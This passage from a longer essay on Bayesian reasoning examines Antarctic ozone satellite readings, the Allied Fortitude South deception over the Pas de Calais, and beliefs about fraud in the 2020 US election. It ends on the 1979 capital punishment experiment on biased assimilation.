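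Before 1985 most scientists thought a large change in ozone was very unlikely. Bhartia and McPeters recall a consensus that industrial chemicals would reduce total ozone by only about 1 per cent a decade, and that the change would show first at a height of about 40 kilometres. Farman and colleagues pointed out that those estimates came from models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north, which scientists often accepted by default for the whole globe. Nobody had good evidence that the models held for the Antarctic spring. Scientists whose prior beliefs allowed even a small chance of a surprise there would have taken low readings more seriously.

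### Many readings and one fault

The satellite made many low readings. Suppose that several neighbouring readings of the same patch of sky all come out at 200, under the original assumptions of a thin-tailed prior and a 2 per cent rate of faults. If faults affect each reading independently, two faults would rarely give the same value, so agreement is strong evidence that the readings are sound. But the readings would also agree if a single fault in the instrument shifted them all to the same wrong level.

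| Readings of 200 | Probability they are all sound, separate faults | Probability they are all sound, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 87% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.3% |

If the faults are independent, a second low reading is enough to overturn the verdict, and the best estimate of ozone drops from 298 to 222. A third lowers it to 208. This works only if someone considers the readings together. A program that compares each reading with 300 and discards the low ones will reject the thousandth just as it did the first. NASA's software kept the flagged values and counted them. The team noticed a sudden rise in the count, which independent faults would not produce over one continent in one month.

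If a fault would affect every reading alike, further readings of 200 slightly strengthen the case for one. Without a fault, a single reading of 200 could come from a true value of 220 and an ordinary error. Ordinary errors average out over many readings, so the true value would have to be about 200, which the prior makes very improbable. As readings accumulate, the odds level off at about 460 to 1 in favour of a fault.

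A separate instrument can break this deadlock, for the same reason that a second team would have helped with Soal's telepathy experiments. A ground reading of 200 is about 1,150 times as probable if the ozone is 200 as if it is normal. One such reading turns odds of 460 to 1 against the satellite into 2.5 to 1 in its favour, and another from a different station would make it almost certain that the satellite was right. A ground reading of 300, like the South Pole's for 1983, is about 525 times as probable if the ozone is normal as if it is 200. On these figures, the South Pole's correct readings for 1984 would only slightly outweigh its wrong ones from the year before.

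However, the NASA team had other reasons for confidence. They had examined the instrument and found no problem, and its readings outside the Antarctic were normal. A general fault should have affected those too, so any remaining fault had to appear only over Antarctica in spring, perhaps because the Sun was low. Farman had reasoned similarly about Halley Bay, where the readings were strange only in spring. The British instrument measured sunlight from the ground and the satellite measured light scattered back into space, so a low Sun was unlikely to cause the same error in both.

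## The Allied deception over the Pas de Calais in 1944

German commanders waiting for the Allied invasion of France in 1944 had almost no independent way to check their intelligence, unlike NASA's team, which settled its doubts by checking the satellite against a second instrument. Allied fighters kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from most of Britain, and historians now believe that the British had caught or recruited every German spy there, according to FAS's *Fortitude South*. Much of what the Germans learned about the invasion was therefore information the Allies had chosen to give them.

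The Allies used deception to protect a belief the Germans already held, that the main landing would come at the Pas de Calais. After the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June, German commanders kept infantry at the Pas de Calais to meet a second landing that the Allies never intended. Seven weeks later, they were only beginning to move it away.

### Why the Pas de Calais

The Germans' guess that the Allies would land at the Pas de Calais was reasonable. A landing there offered the narrowest crossing, a port and the shortest distance to Germany, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Neptune* explains, and invaders had used the route for centuries. Tidewater's *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, an online summary of an article by Craig Bickell, quotes further reasons that Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, gave on 5 June. The Pas de Calais held the launch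 sites for Germany's new V-weapons and lay on the quickest route to the factories of the Ruhr. "If I was Montgomery I would attack the Pas de Calais," he said.

*Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) reports that in 1943 the German high command had named the Pas de Calais coast as the likely decisive point. The army and navy prepared accordingly. By the end of April 1944, engineers had put 93 of the 132 coastal guns in the Pas de Calais and the neighbouring sector under concrete, compared with 27 of 47 in Normandy.

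The Germans had also concluded on their own that the Allies might launch a diversion first. *German Defense Measures, 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history on ibiblio, reports that General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, saw the 22 January landing at Anzio in Italy as perhaps the first of several attacks meant to scatter German reserves before the main assault across the Channel. The Allied chiefs did not approve their deception plan until 18 February, so the Germans already held both beliefs it relied on.

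### An army that did not exist

Fortitude South was the part of the plan that concerned the Channel coast. It centred on the First United States Army Group, which was supposedly waiting in south-east England to cross to the Pas de Calais. The group had begun as a real planning staff with no troops. Colonel David Strangeways, who rewrote the plan, assigned it a mixture of real and invented formations. The Allies named General George Patton, whom the Germans rated highly, as its commander. After the real landing, the Allies planned to suggest that Normandy was a diversion and that Patton would attack once the German reserves had gone there.

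Controlled agents carried out most of the deception. The best known was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to run a network of 27 agents across Britain, all of them imaginary, and exchanged more than 500 radio messages with his German controllers in Madrid in the five months before the landing. The Germans trusted him enough to award him the Iron Cross. Agreement among 27 informants would have looked like strong evidence to a German analyst, but all their reports came from Pujol, so together they were no stronger evidence than a single report.

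The agents reported shoulder badges and vehicle markings, and seldom announced any plan. German analysts assembled these details into a picture of the Allied forces. Much of what the agents reported was true, especially for south-central England, where real invasion troops were gathering, so anyone who checked it would have trusted the source more. The Allies also broadcast the radio traffic of imaginary units and moored dummy landing craft along the coast. It is unclear whether these measures helped. FAS gives the radio deception a major role, but Roger Fleetwood-Hesketh, who had worked on the plan, later wrote that he knew of no evidence that either the radio traffic or the dummies had contributed.

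In April and May, German army intelligence put the Allied force at 75 to 90 divisions, but the Allies had 37 for the invasion. Podliska and colleagues attribute the error to double agents and to rivalry between German offices. In Tidewater's account of the rivalry, the SS security service wanted to justify sending troops to Russia and cut the estimates before they reached Hitler, so intelligence officers doubled them in advance. If that is right, the officers were already looking for divisions to add to their lists when the Allies began inventing fictitious ones.

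### How a landing becomes a diversion

According to *Assault on Fortress Europe* (2020), the Allies put 180,000 troops ashore on the first day and 875,000 by the end of June. Even from landings this large, the Germans could infer little about whether Normandy was the main invasion unless they knew how many troops the Allies still had in Britain, and the invented army misled them about that number.

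Suppose a German general gave the Pas de Calais a 90 per cent chance of being the site of the main attack and Normandy 10 per cent. If the main attack was planned for Normandy, a large landing there was certain. If it was planned for the Pas de Calais, the Allies would have made a large landing in Normandy first only if they had enough troops to do both. Say the chance of that was one in twenty if they had 37 divisions, and one in two if they had 80. After the Normandy landing, a general who knew the true figure of 37 would lower his estimate for the Pas de Calais to 31 per cent, while one who believed the false figure of 80 would lower it only to 82 per cent.

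After that, every quiet week was evidence against a second landing. Suppose that if one was coming, it had a one in four chance of happening in any given week.

| Weeks without a second landing | Main attack still to come, if the Allies have 37 divisions | Main attack still to come, if they have 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 82% |
| 2 | 20% | 72% |
| 4 | 12% | 59% |
| 6 | 7% | 44% |

The percentages rest on invented inputs, but the difference between the columns shows what the deception had to achieve. The general already believed that the Pas de Calais was the target, so the Allies only had to sustain that belief. They did so by supplying an auxiliary assumption, that a large army was in reserve.

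The Allies also gave the Germans reasons to keep expecting a landing at the Pas de Calais as weeks passed without one. In late June Strangeways revised the story so that Patton's army group had given up units to reinforce a struggling Normandy front and would be ready, with fresh ones, towards the end of July. A general who believed this would not expect a landing in the first half of July, so the lack of one would not make him doubt the story. When Patton turned up in Normandy, the Allies spread the rumour that Eisenhower had demoted him for refusing to hand his units over to Montgomery. Le Verrier had defended his belief in Vulcan in much the same way, adjusting the planet's orbit after each failed prediction, but he devised the explanations himself rather than receiving them from an enemy.

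At least one German commander suspected deceit, as many scientists did when they read Soal's telepathy scores. On 26 April Admiral Theodor Krancke, the naval commander in the west, noted that aerial photographs showed no activity in the ports of south-east England, which was good evidence against an army waiting there. He concluded that the landing would come further west, perhaps on the Cotentin peninsula in Normandy. Yet according to ibiblio, he went on expecting large-scale landings at the Pas de Calais, and on 4 June he decided that no attack was imminent and that there was a good chance the Allied preparations were a huge hoax. The Allies were in fact bluffing about where they would land, and they landed in Normandy two days later.

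### What the Germans did

The Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1952), a Canadian study of German wartime documents, traces German fears of a second landing through June and July. The dates below for the two armoured divisions come from Tidewater.

| Date in 1944 | Decision or assessment |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Hitler releases the 1st SS Panzer Division, near the Belgian coast, for Normandy |
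| 10 June | Hitler cancels the release |
| 12 June | The high command orders the II SS Panzer Corps, sent east in March, back to France |
| 17 June | Hitler releases the 1st SS Panzer Division again; it arrives on 25 June |
| 10 July | The army group in northern France still fears a second landing |
| 18 July | The high command releases the 116th Panzer Division |
| 21 July | Commanders think a second landing less probable |
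| 27 July | They no longer expect one, and infantry of the Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Pas de Calais, starts for Normandy |

The entry for 12 June shows that the Germans were willing to bring an armoured corps back from the Russian front to fight in Normandy. Yet they left most of the Fifteenth Army's infantry in place, though it was much closer to the fighting. By 20 July their new commander in the west, Günther von Kluge, had concluded that too many forces were on quiet fronts and too few were in Normandy.

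### Magruder's principle

The first of ten deception maxims in the US Army field manual *FM 90-2 Chapter 1* is Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general. It holds that getting an enemy to keep a belief is generally easier than changing it with false evidence. The manual's main example is the Allies' Fortitude South.

A deceiver who wants to raise someone's confidence in a falsehood from 10 to 90 per cent must supply false evidence with a combined strength of 81 to 1. If the person is already 90 per cent sure, the deceiver only has to cancel any true evidence that arrives. As with Brody's voters, a strong prior greatly reduces the disinformation needed over a short period, and the Allies wanted the deception to last only a few weeks.

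The manual also cites a survey of 131 historical deceptions. In 110 of them (84 per cent), planners built on something the enemy already believed. That figure measures how often planners used the method, and it would be just as high if the method made no difference. More relevantly, the manual states that surprise was more probable in those 110 cases than in the rest. That comparison is weak, though, because it relies on only 21 other cases, and because historians who know that a deception succeeded may find it easier to identify the belief it exploited. The survey also lacks a comparison group of enemies who held a strong false belief but were not targets of deception, some of whom would have been surprised anyway.

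A deceiver can also create the prior belief and then exploit it. In early 1942 the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until its operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. On 12 February three German warships escaped from Brest while the radar was jammed. In a 1981 CIA study quoted in the manual, deceptions that included false alarms of this general kind achieved surprise in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for deceptions without false alarms.

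### How much did the deception achieve?

The deception had mixed results before the landing. In March Hitler suddenly decided that the Allies would probably land in Normandy or Brittany. His reason is unclear, according to Ibiblio's history, which calls it the best guess any German made. He pressed the point in late April, and in May the army moved a division, a parachute regiment and several smaller units into the Cotentin. Rommel, who commanded the army group on the northern coast, had already moved the 21st Panzer Division to Caen, just behind what became the British beaches. Bickell counts these moves as failures of the deception, according to Tidewater. But Rommel and Rundstedt saw the Cotentin as a target for airborne troops, separate from the main attack. By 27 May Hitler was telling the Japanese ambassador that the Allies would make diversionary attacks first and then launch the main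 attack across the Strait of Dover.

Reserves also reached Normandy late, or not at all, for other reasons. The high command controlled four mobile divisions, and when Rundstedt's chief of staff asked for them before five in the morning on 6 June, it refused. Three of the four were within easy marching distance of Normandy, so the threat to the Pas de Calais can hardly have kept them from the beaches that day. Much of the "mobile" infantry moved by bicycle and horse. Allied bombers had wrecked railways and the bridges over the Seine, which slowed any unit that did set off. The 1st SS Panzer Division took eight days to arrive even after its second release.

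Some historians call Fortitude South the greatest deception in military history, while others think the Allies could have won without it. Podliska and colleagues blame Krancke and Hugo Sperrle, the air commander in the west, for failing to carry out a sound plan on the day of the landing. Bickell's position, as Tidewater reports it, seems the most defensible. It holds that the deception had limited success before 6 June and more afterwards, when it kept the Germans convinced until the end of June that Normandy was a major but subsidiary attack.

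### Would the belief have lasted by itself?

German troops stayed at the Pas de Calais, but this is weak evidence that the deception worked, because Rundstedt would have kept many of them there anyway for his own reasons. The Allies misread similar evidence in Norway, which they had threatened with another invented army. Decoded German messages showed no large movement of troops out of Norway, and the planners in London took this as proof of success. According to the US Army manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he thought of Norway as his "zone of destiny", regardless of the Allied deception.

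FAS notes that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports to the high command, but this is weak evidence that they influenced him, because people readily cite reports that agree with them. A decision that changed soon after a false message arrived would be stronger evidence, and the best candidate concerns the 1st SS Panzer Division, which Hitler released on 8 June. That night another double agent, a Polish officer codenamed Brutus, reported Patton as saying that the diversion was going so well that it was time to start operations around Calais. Hitler cancelled the release on 10 June. His prior belief had been much the same two days earlier, so it alone does not explain the reversal. A German record of the 10 June discussion would make the case much stronger if it mentioned the agents, and would weaken it if it gave some other reason.

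The Allies kept the deception going until 28 September, but the Germans had stopped expecting a second landing by 27 July. False reports could delay the correction but could not prevent it once so many Allied troops were ashore and the date set for Patton's attack was near.

The estimate of 75 to 90 divisions perhaps offers the most direct test. Historians could trace each nonexistent division to the German document where it first appeared. Divisions that came from an agent's report were products of the deception. Any that German officers added to get round the SS would have been on the list without the deception, and would have made a second landing look possible even if Garbo had never sent a message.

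## Beliefs about fraud during the 2020 American vote count

In 2020 many supporters of Donald Trump explained Joe Biden's announced victory by supposing that fraud had reversed the true result, much as German commanders in 1944 explained the Normandy landing by supposing that a second army was waiting in England. Brody's simulated voter represents these supporters. Their claim is false. Several recounts and audits confirmed the count, as Greenberg (2022) reported for PolitiFact in *Most Republicans still falsely believe Trump's stolen election claims*. But a false belief can come from sound reasoning, and three researchers used the days of the count to test whether this one could.

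### Two maps

For *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (2023), Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager surveyed 1,642 Americans on 4 November 2020, the day after the election, while six key states were still counting votes. Dartmouth, where two of the three worked, describes the procedure in *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems*. Participants first reported which candidate they wanted to win and how strongly, how likely they thought that candidate was to win the true vote (the vote without any fraud), and how likely they thought fraud was to affect the outcome. The researchers then showed each person one of two maps, chosen at random, that filled in the undecided states so that either Biden or Trump won. Participants rated fraud again as if the map were correct. About three months later, some of them reported who they thought had truly won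 and whom any fraud had helped.

Supporters of both candidates believed more strongly in fraud after seeing their candidate lose, and less strongly after seeing their candidate win. The more they preferred their candidate, the more their belief changed. About a third of the sample attributed a loss almost entirely to fraud.

This looks like wishful thinking, and the researchers call the changes "desirability effects", but they argue that a person with no wishes could respond the same way.

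### Three beliefs and an announced loss

Their model starts from three beliefs a person holds before seeing the map: who will win the true vote, how common fraud is, and whom fraud helps. It then uses Bayes's rule to update those beliefs based on the announced result. The model does not include which candidate the person wants to win.

A simplified version, in which fraud can only reverse a true win for the voter's own candidate, shows how this works. Suppose a voter is 90 per cent sure that the candidate truly won, and gives fraud a 10 per cent chance of reversing such a win. The voter then hears that the candidate lost. This could have happened in two ways:

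- The candidate won and fraud reversed the result (90 per cent × 10 per cent = 9 per cent).
- The candidate really lost (10 per cent).

Fraud accounts for 9 of the 19 percentage points, so the voter should think it 47 per cent likely that fraud caused the loss. For a voter who was only 50 per cent sure of a true win, fraud accounts for 5 of 55 points, and the probability is 9 per cent. This is Strevens's formula again, with the true win as the theory and an honest count as the auxiliary assumption.

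Before the announcement, the first voter gives a 9 per cent probability to a stolen win. An announced loss raises that to 47 per cent, and an announced win lowers it to zero. The second voter starts at 5 per cent and moves to 9 per cent after a loss or zero after a win. Both voters follow the pattern found in the survey, and the one surer of winning shows it more strongly. Keen supporters tend to be more confident of winning, so the model can reproduce the link with preference even though preference is not one of its inputs.

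| Sure of a true win beforehand | Fraud would reverse 1% of such wins | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 23% |
| 70% | 2% | 19% | 41% |
| 90% | 8% | 47% | 73% |
| 99% | 50% | 91% | 97% |

The table gives the probability that a voter should assign to fraud after an announced loss. A voter needs extreme starting beliefs to attribute the loss almost entirely to fraud. Someone who thinks fraud has a 10 per cent chance of reversing a true win must begin about 99 per cent sure that their candidate truly won to end up 90 per cent sure of fraud. Someone who begins 90 per cent sure would have to think that fraud reverses every true win. If the third of the sample who attributed the loss almost entirely to fraud were reasoning by Bayes's rule, they had extreme priors.

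Beliefs about whom fraud helps also matter. Suppose a voter thinks fraud has a 5 per cent chance of reversing the result, whichever side truly won. If the voter also thinks each candidate is equally likely to have truly won, the announced result doesn't change that estimate. If the voter is 90 per cent sure that their candidate truly won, an announced loss raises the estimate to 32 per cent, and an announced win lowers it to 0.6 per cent.

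Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues compared their model with models in which people believe what they want to believe, and with models that left out part of the three-belief system. The full model fitted the answers best. This is good evidence that people's answers about fraud were consistent with their other beliefs, but much weaker evidence that those other beliefs were reasonable.

### Wishes hidden in the priors

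In a conference abstract a year earlier, Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager (2022) described the result as "rational inference from biased prior beliefs". The model takes the priors as given. Wanting Trump to win may have made people surer that he would win, and readier to think that Democrats cheat, before they saw a map. If so, their wishes affected their answers through the priors, and a model with no term for wishes would fit just as well.

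Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, tried to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs during the 2016 presidential campaign. They asked 900 people who they wanted to win and who they thought would win, then gave them evidence that agreed or disagreed with each answer. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. This is evidence that wishes can affect how people revise their beliefs directly, as well as through their prior beliefs. The study was about forecasts, though, not accusations of fraud.

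Survey data from 2020 suggest that expectations also matter. According to *Suspicious Minds*, losing voters who had not expected defeat lowered their rating of the count's accuracy by about half a point more than those who had expected it. Independents and Biden voters who had not predicted Biden's victory also lowered their ratings, by 0.34 and 0.28 points respectively. The Biden voters got the result they wanted, so disappointment cannot explain their loss of trust. The larger drop among losing voters could come from disappointment or from a belief that fraud mostly helps the other side.

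Some of the priors were older than the 2020 campaign. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud*, a 2021 article in *Electoral Studies*, found in national surveys from 2012 to 2020 that belief in election fraud was common, stable over time, and only occasionally related to party. Other priors came from people whom voters trusted. In *Why do So Many People Believe the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election was Stolen?*, Nussbaum (2026) gives a Bayesian account, arguing that Trump's supporters took his confident assertions as strong evidence because they saw him as competent and on their side. Yet people may trust a politician partly because they want that politician to win, so wishful thinking may still influence what they believe.

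*Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* goes further and argues that both explanations can be true at once. It proposes that people who adopt a goal have feelings that act as private information, which tends to favour the conclusion that suits the goal. Two groups with identical priors and opposite goals could then reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence by fully Bayesian calculation. If so, a good fit to a Bayesian model cannot rule out wishful thinking.

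### A psychological immune system

In *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that Bayesian models fail altogether for the beliefs people care about most. He proposes that people have a "psychological immune system". Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and people change their beliefs to relieve it. The more a person identifies with a belief, the more strongly the system defends it.

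Mandelbaum's main evidence is a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson. Participants read an article, supposedly suppressed at the request of the World Council of Churches, about newly found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who rejected the article did not change their belief, as a Bayesian might expect. Christians who accepted the article came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God. Mandelbaum argues that no choice of priors could produce this, because these people had accepted that the evidence counted against their belief.

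Belief in fraud can rise after an announced loss without the kind of protection Mandelbaum describes, because fraud makes such an announcement more probable. The belief that one's candidate truly won is a better test. In the worked example, that belief must fall from 90 to 47 per cent, whereas a protected belief would stay the same or rise.

The nearest evidence is a survey of 617 Trump voters reported in *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* (Pennycook and Rand, 2021). It took place on 10 November, three days after the major news organisations had called the election for Biden. About 65 per cent thought it more likely that Trump had won, and 30 per cent were at least 95 per cent sure of it. A Bayesian who saw a 10 per cent chance that fraud would turn a Trump win into a call for Biden would have needed to start about 99.5 per cent sure of a Trump win to be 95 per cent sure after the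 announcement. If the chance of such fraud were even, the starting figure would be about 97 per cent. Those are very high priors for a close election, but false claims of fraud had circulated for months, and Trump's early lead had shrunk as officials counted postal votes. Without a measure of what the same voters believed beforehand, the figures fit either theory.

Ibrahim Haydar, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, replies to Mandelbaum in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (2025). Haydar points out that only twelve Christians in Batson's study accepted the article, all from one youth programme for schoolgirls in New Jersey, and that nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found no similar reversals.

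Haydar also offers an explanation in case the effect is real, though it is weaker than the objection to the data. Nobody can consider all the evidence at once, so the mind draws a sample of it, and the sample favours evidence that has proved useful before. A person can accept a new article and still draw mostly on old, supportive evidence when next asked about the belief. Haydar grants that no Bayesian process could by itself produce the reversal, and so attributes it to the earlier step that selects the evidence. This keeps Bayes's rule intact, but a person who keeps sampling the same old evidence will still end up with the wrong answer, much like Rabin and Schrag's reasoner who misreads signals. Haydar also admits that what determines the sample is poorly understood.

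Some partisans may also exaggerate their beliefs in surveys to show support for their side. Haydar cites experiments in which partisans gave more moderate answers when offered small payments for correct ones. Polls on the 2020 election may therefore overstate how many people firmly believe there was fraud.

Greenberg reports that some Trump supporters told researchers that the more they heard the election was fair, the more they believed it wasn't. This resembles the effect Mandelbaum describes, except that these people rejected the reports. Someone who thinks guilty officials issue more denials than innocent ones can treat each denial as a sign of guilt without breaking Bayes's rule. Mandelbaum accepts that such reasoning is fairly common, so he bases his argument on people who accept the evidence.

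### Belief as an unconscious bet

Francesco Rigoli, a psychologist at City St George's, University of London, gives motive a precise role and keeps Bayes's rule. In the model that Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, sets out, the mind first calculates the probability of each hypothesis from the evidence. It then unconsciously works out how much the person stands to gain from accepting each one, and the person consciously believes the one with the greater expected value:

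value of believing A = sum over each hypothesis H of (value of believing A if H is true × probability of H)

Rigoli compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the better bet because the reward would be infinite. Pascal recommended choosing beliefs this way, and Rigoli suggests that people already do something like it without knowing it.

In Rigoli's illustrations, a correct belief can be worth 5 and a mistaken one 2. With these values, for the voter who gives fraud a 47 per cent probability after an announced loss, believing that the election was stolen is worth 3.42 and believing that the candidate lost fairly is worth 3.58, so the voter accepts the loss. If believing in fraud also pleases the voter's friends, and this adds 0.2 whether or not the belief is true, the voter believes in fraud. The voter with a 9 per cent probability would need a bonus of about 2.5.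 In this model, a small motive can change a nearly balanced judgement, but changing a lopsided one takes a much larger motive, so the priors still matter a great deal.

The bonus depends on what the person gains by holding the belief. Wanting Trump to have won has no effect by itself in Rigoli's model, because a true victory would be equally welcome whatever the voter believed. Rigoli also considers a different idea, that wishes raise the prior. It predicts that people generally overrate the chances of things they want, and he finds the evidence for this mixed. He finds better support for the claim that people's judgements depend on the consequences of being wrong. In one experiment, people thought a child more likely to pick a poisonous apple when the child's father could still build a fence than when he was powerless. Rigoli aims to state the theory clearly and leaves open how much motive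 contributes in practice.

### Saying and doing

Under Bayes's rule, what people think they would believe on learning a fact should match what they do believe once they learn it. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested this in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* with 2,000 Americans and nine political issues, none of them the 2020 election.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Closely Held Political Beliefs Often Immune to Conflicting Information* describes the question about crime. Participants learned that the FBI put the murder rate in the two largest cities with Democratic mayors at 6.7 per 100,000 people, and guessed the rate in the two largest with Republican mayors. One group then learned the true figure, 13.5. A second group considered what they would think if the FBI figure were 13.5, without learning that it was. A control group got no figure. All three groups gave opinions on related matters, such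 as whether the policies of Democratic mayors cause crime.

Across the nine issues, people in the hypothetical group gave clearly different opinions from the control group, so they expected such facts to change their minds. But people who learned the true facts gave opinions statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap was widest for facts unwelcome to the person's own side, among both Democrats and Republicans.

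Lilley and Wheaton designed the study to address a weakness in earlier research. Facts that partisans find unwelcome are usually also far from their priors, and a Bayesian may reasonably distrust a surprising report. But the hypothetical question named the same source, so a Bayesian would apply the same distrust when answering it. Distrust of the FBI therefore can't explain why people said the figure would change their beliefs and then didn't change them.

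The evidence for motivated reasoning is good but not conclusive. The hypothetical group considered three possible figures for each issue, which may have suggested that the figure should matter. The study also measured opinions on policy, not judgments of how likely a fact was to be true. Only five of the nine issues individually showed a statistically significant gap, though the sample for each was small.

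The result also raises doubt about the November 2020 maps, which were hypothetical too. If people overstate how much unwelcome news would change their minds, Trump supporters may actually have given up less of their belief that he truly won than their answers to the maps implied.

Lilley and Wheaton found that it helped to ask people the hypothetical question before telling them the fact. People then mostly kept to their earlier answer, but this commitment had little effect on a closely related question and had weakened a week later.

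### Six years of contrary evidence

Many Republicans have continued to believe that the 2020 election was illegitimate. In June 2022, Greenberg reported that in poll after poll about 70 per cent of Republicans did not think Biden was the legitimate winner. In April 2026, Reuters (2026) reported that 63 per cent of Republicans believed the election was stolen, a share that had hardly changed in recent years, compared with 9 per cent of Democrats. In June 2026, YouGov's *Half of Republicans say 2020 presidential election was rigged* (2026) reported that 50 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of all Americans said the election was rigged. Among Republicans, 66 per cent of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement said so, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. The polls worded their questions differently, so the fall from 70 to 50 per cent is not a reliable sign of decline.

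The belief in fraud survives partly because people keep hearing the claim. NPR's *Many GOP candidates still echo Trump's 2020 claims* (2026) reported in September that many Republican candidates were still repeating it, although some Republican voters wanted to move on. Recounts, audits and court rulings should weaken the belief, but whether they do depends on whom the voter trusts.

Consider the voter who thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that fraud caused the loss. If an honest check, such as a recount, would expose fraud three times in four, one clean check lowers that probability to 18 per cent, and a second independent one lowers it to 5 per cent. But if the voter also thinks there is a four in five chance that, if there was fraud, all the checkers were part of it, one clean check lowers the probability only to 43 per cent, and no number of further checks can bring it below about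 42 per cent. The suspected conspiracy has the same effect as a flaw that several telepathy laboratories might share.

Pennycook and Rand asked 617 Trump voters what would persuade them that Biden's victory was legitimate. Of these, 22 per cent already accepted it. Another 21 per cent would accept it if Trump either conceded or lost in court, 6 per cent only if he lost in court, and 11 per cent only if he conceded. The other 40 per cent would not accept it in either case. The 11 per cent may have distrusted the courts but would have believed a concession because it came from Trump himself. Trump voters who knew more about politics were more likely to hold false beliefs about the election, while those who did better on a test of analytic thinking were less likely to hold them.

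Republicans' trust in the count also fell again after a later defeat. After the party lost the midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of Republicans trusted the accuracy of the count. More than 80 per cent had expressed confidence in it after Trump's victory in 2024.

### Which beliefs to correct

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that changing a belief in fraud may require targeting several beliefs at once instead of debunking the fraud claim directly. Botvinik-Nezer told Dartmouth that a correction may need to convince people that most voters did not prefer their candidate. Wager advised focusing on the auxiliary beliefs that let people explain away the result.

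The table shows why. A voter who was 99 per cent sure their candidate would truly win, and who gave fraud a 10 per cent chance of reversing that win, is 91 per cent sure of fraud after the candidate is declared the loser. Convincing this voter that fraud was ten times less likely to reverse a win lowers that figure only to 50 per cent. Convincing them instead that a true win was only 90 per cent likely lowers it to 47 per cent, and convincing them of both lowers it to 8 per cent.

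The advice follows from the model, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers varied the announced winner and not the correction. The advice is also hard to follow because this voter distrusts the official count, which is the best evidence of whom most people preferred. A correction would have to use evidence that the supposed fraud could not have affected, such as pre-election polls, and the voter would have to trust the pollsters.

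## The capital punishment experiment of 1979

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on how people use a belief to judge the evidence about it. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one supporting each side. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) reported that the groups moved further apart. In later experiments, people also thought better of the study that supported their own side. But experimenters who measured beliefs before and afterwards have not found the groups moving apart.

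### One study on each side

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study supported deterrence and the other contradicted it. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain why students favoured one conclusion.

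Students first saw a card with only a study's result and reported how far it had changed their minds on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the method and the criticisms of it, rated the study, explained their ratings in writing, and again reported any change of mind. They repeated these steps for the other study.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment in 2014 with 118 people online, using the same design and lightly updated materials.

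| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study for deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study against it? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence after both | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.8 | −3.5 |

Both times, each group rated the study that supported its side two to four points more convincing, and said it was surer of its original view afterward.

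When the 1979 students had seen only the result cards, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment shifted their beliefs in the direction of each result. Supporters' belief in deterrence fell by 0.9 points after the result against it, and opponents' rose by 0.7 points after the result in its favour. Once they had read the methods and criticisms, the unwelcome results had the opposite effect. Supporters reported being 0.7 points surer of deterrence after the study against it, and opponents 1.0 points less sure after the study for it. This shift is harder to defend than rating the study poorly, because a study that someone thinks worthless should not change their belief.

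Lord and colleagues concluded that social science research will "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate" (quoted in Coppock, 2021, *Persuasion in Parallel*).

### Do the groups really move apart?

The last row of the table shows how much people thought they had changed. A more direct method is to ask for their opinions before and after seeing the evidence and measure the difference. Guess and Coppock report that no replication using the direct method has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find it on capital punishment, but in people's reports of their own change. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) describe polarization as real but infrequent, and distinguish it from what happens when people begin neutral and work out a position. A few individuals may therefore move apart while the group averages do not.

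People's reports of how their opinions changed may be misleading, because someone who has just found flaws in an opposing study feels more certain and mistakes this for a change of opinion.

The 1979 design also lacked a comparison group, since every student read the same mixture. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added one. They randomly assigned people to read two reports, each of which could favour deterrence, go against it or be inconclusive. The article's *Errata* gives a corrected count of 686 participants. Belief in deterrence was about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, among people who had read two reports for it than among those who had read two against. The difference was about the same for supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty also differed in the direction of the evidence, but by less, 0.68 points among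 supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

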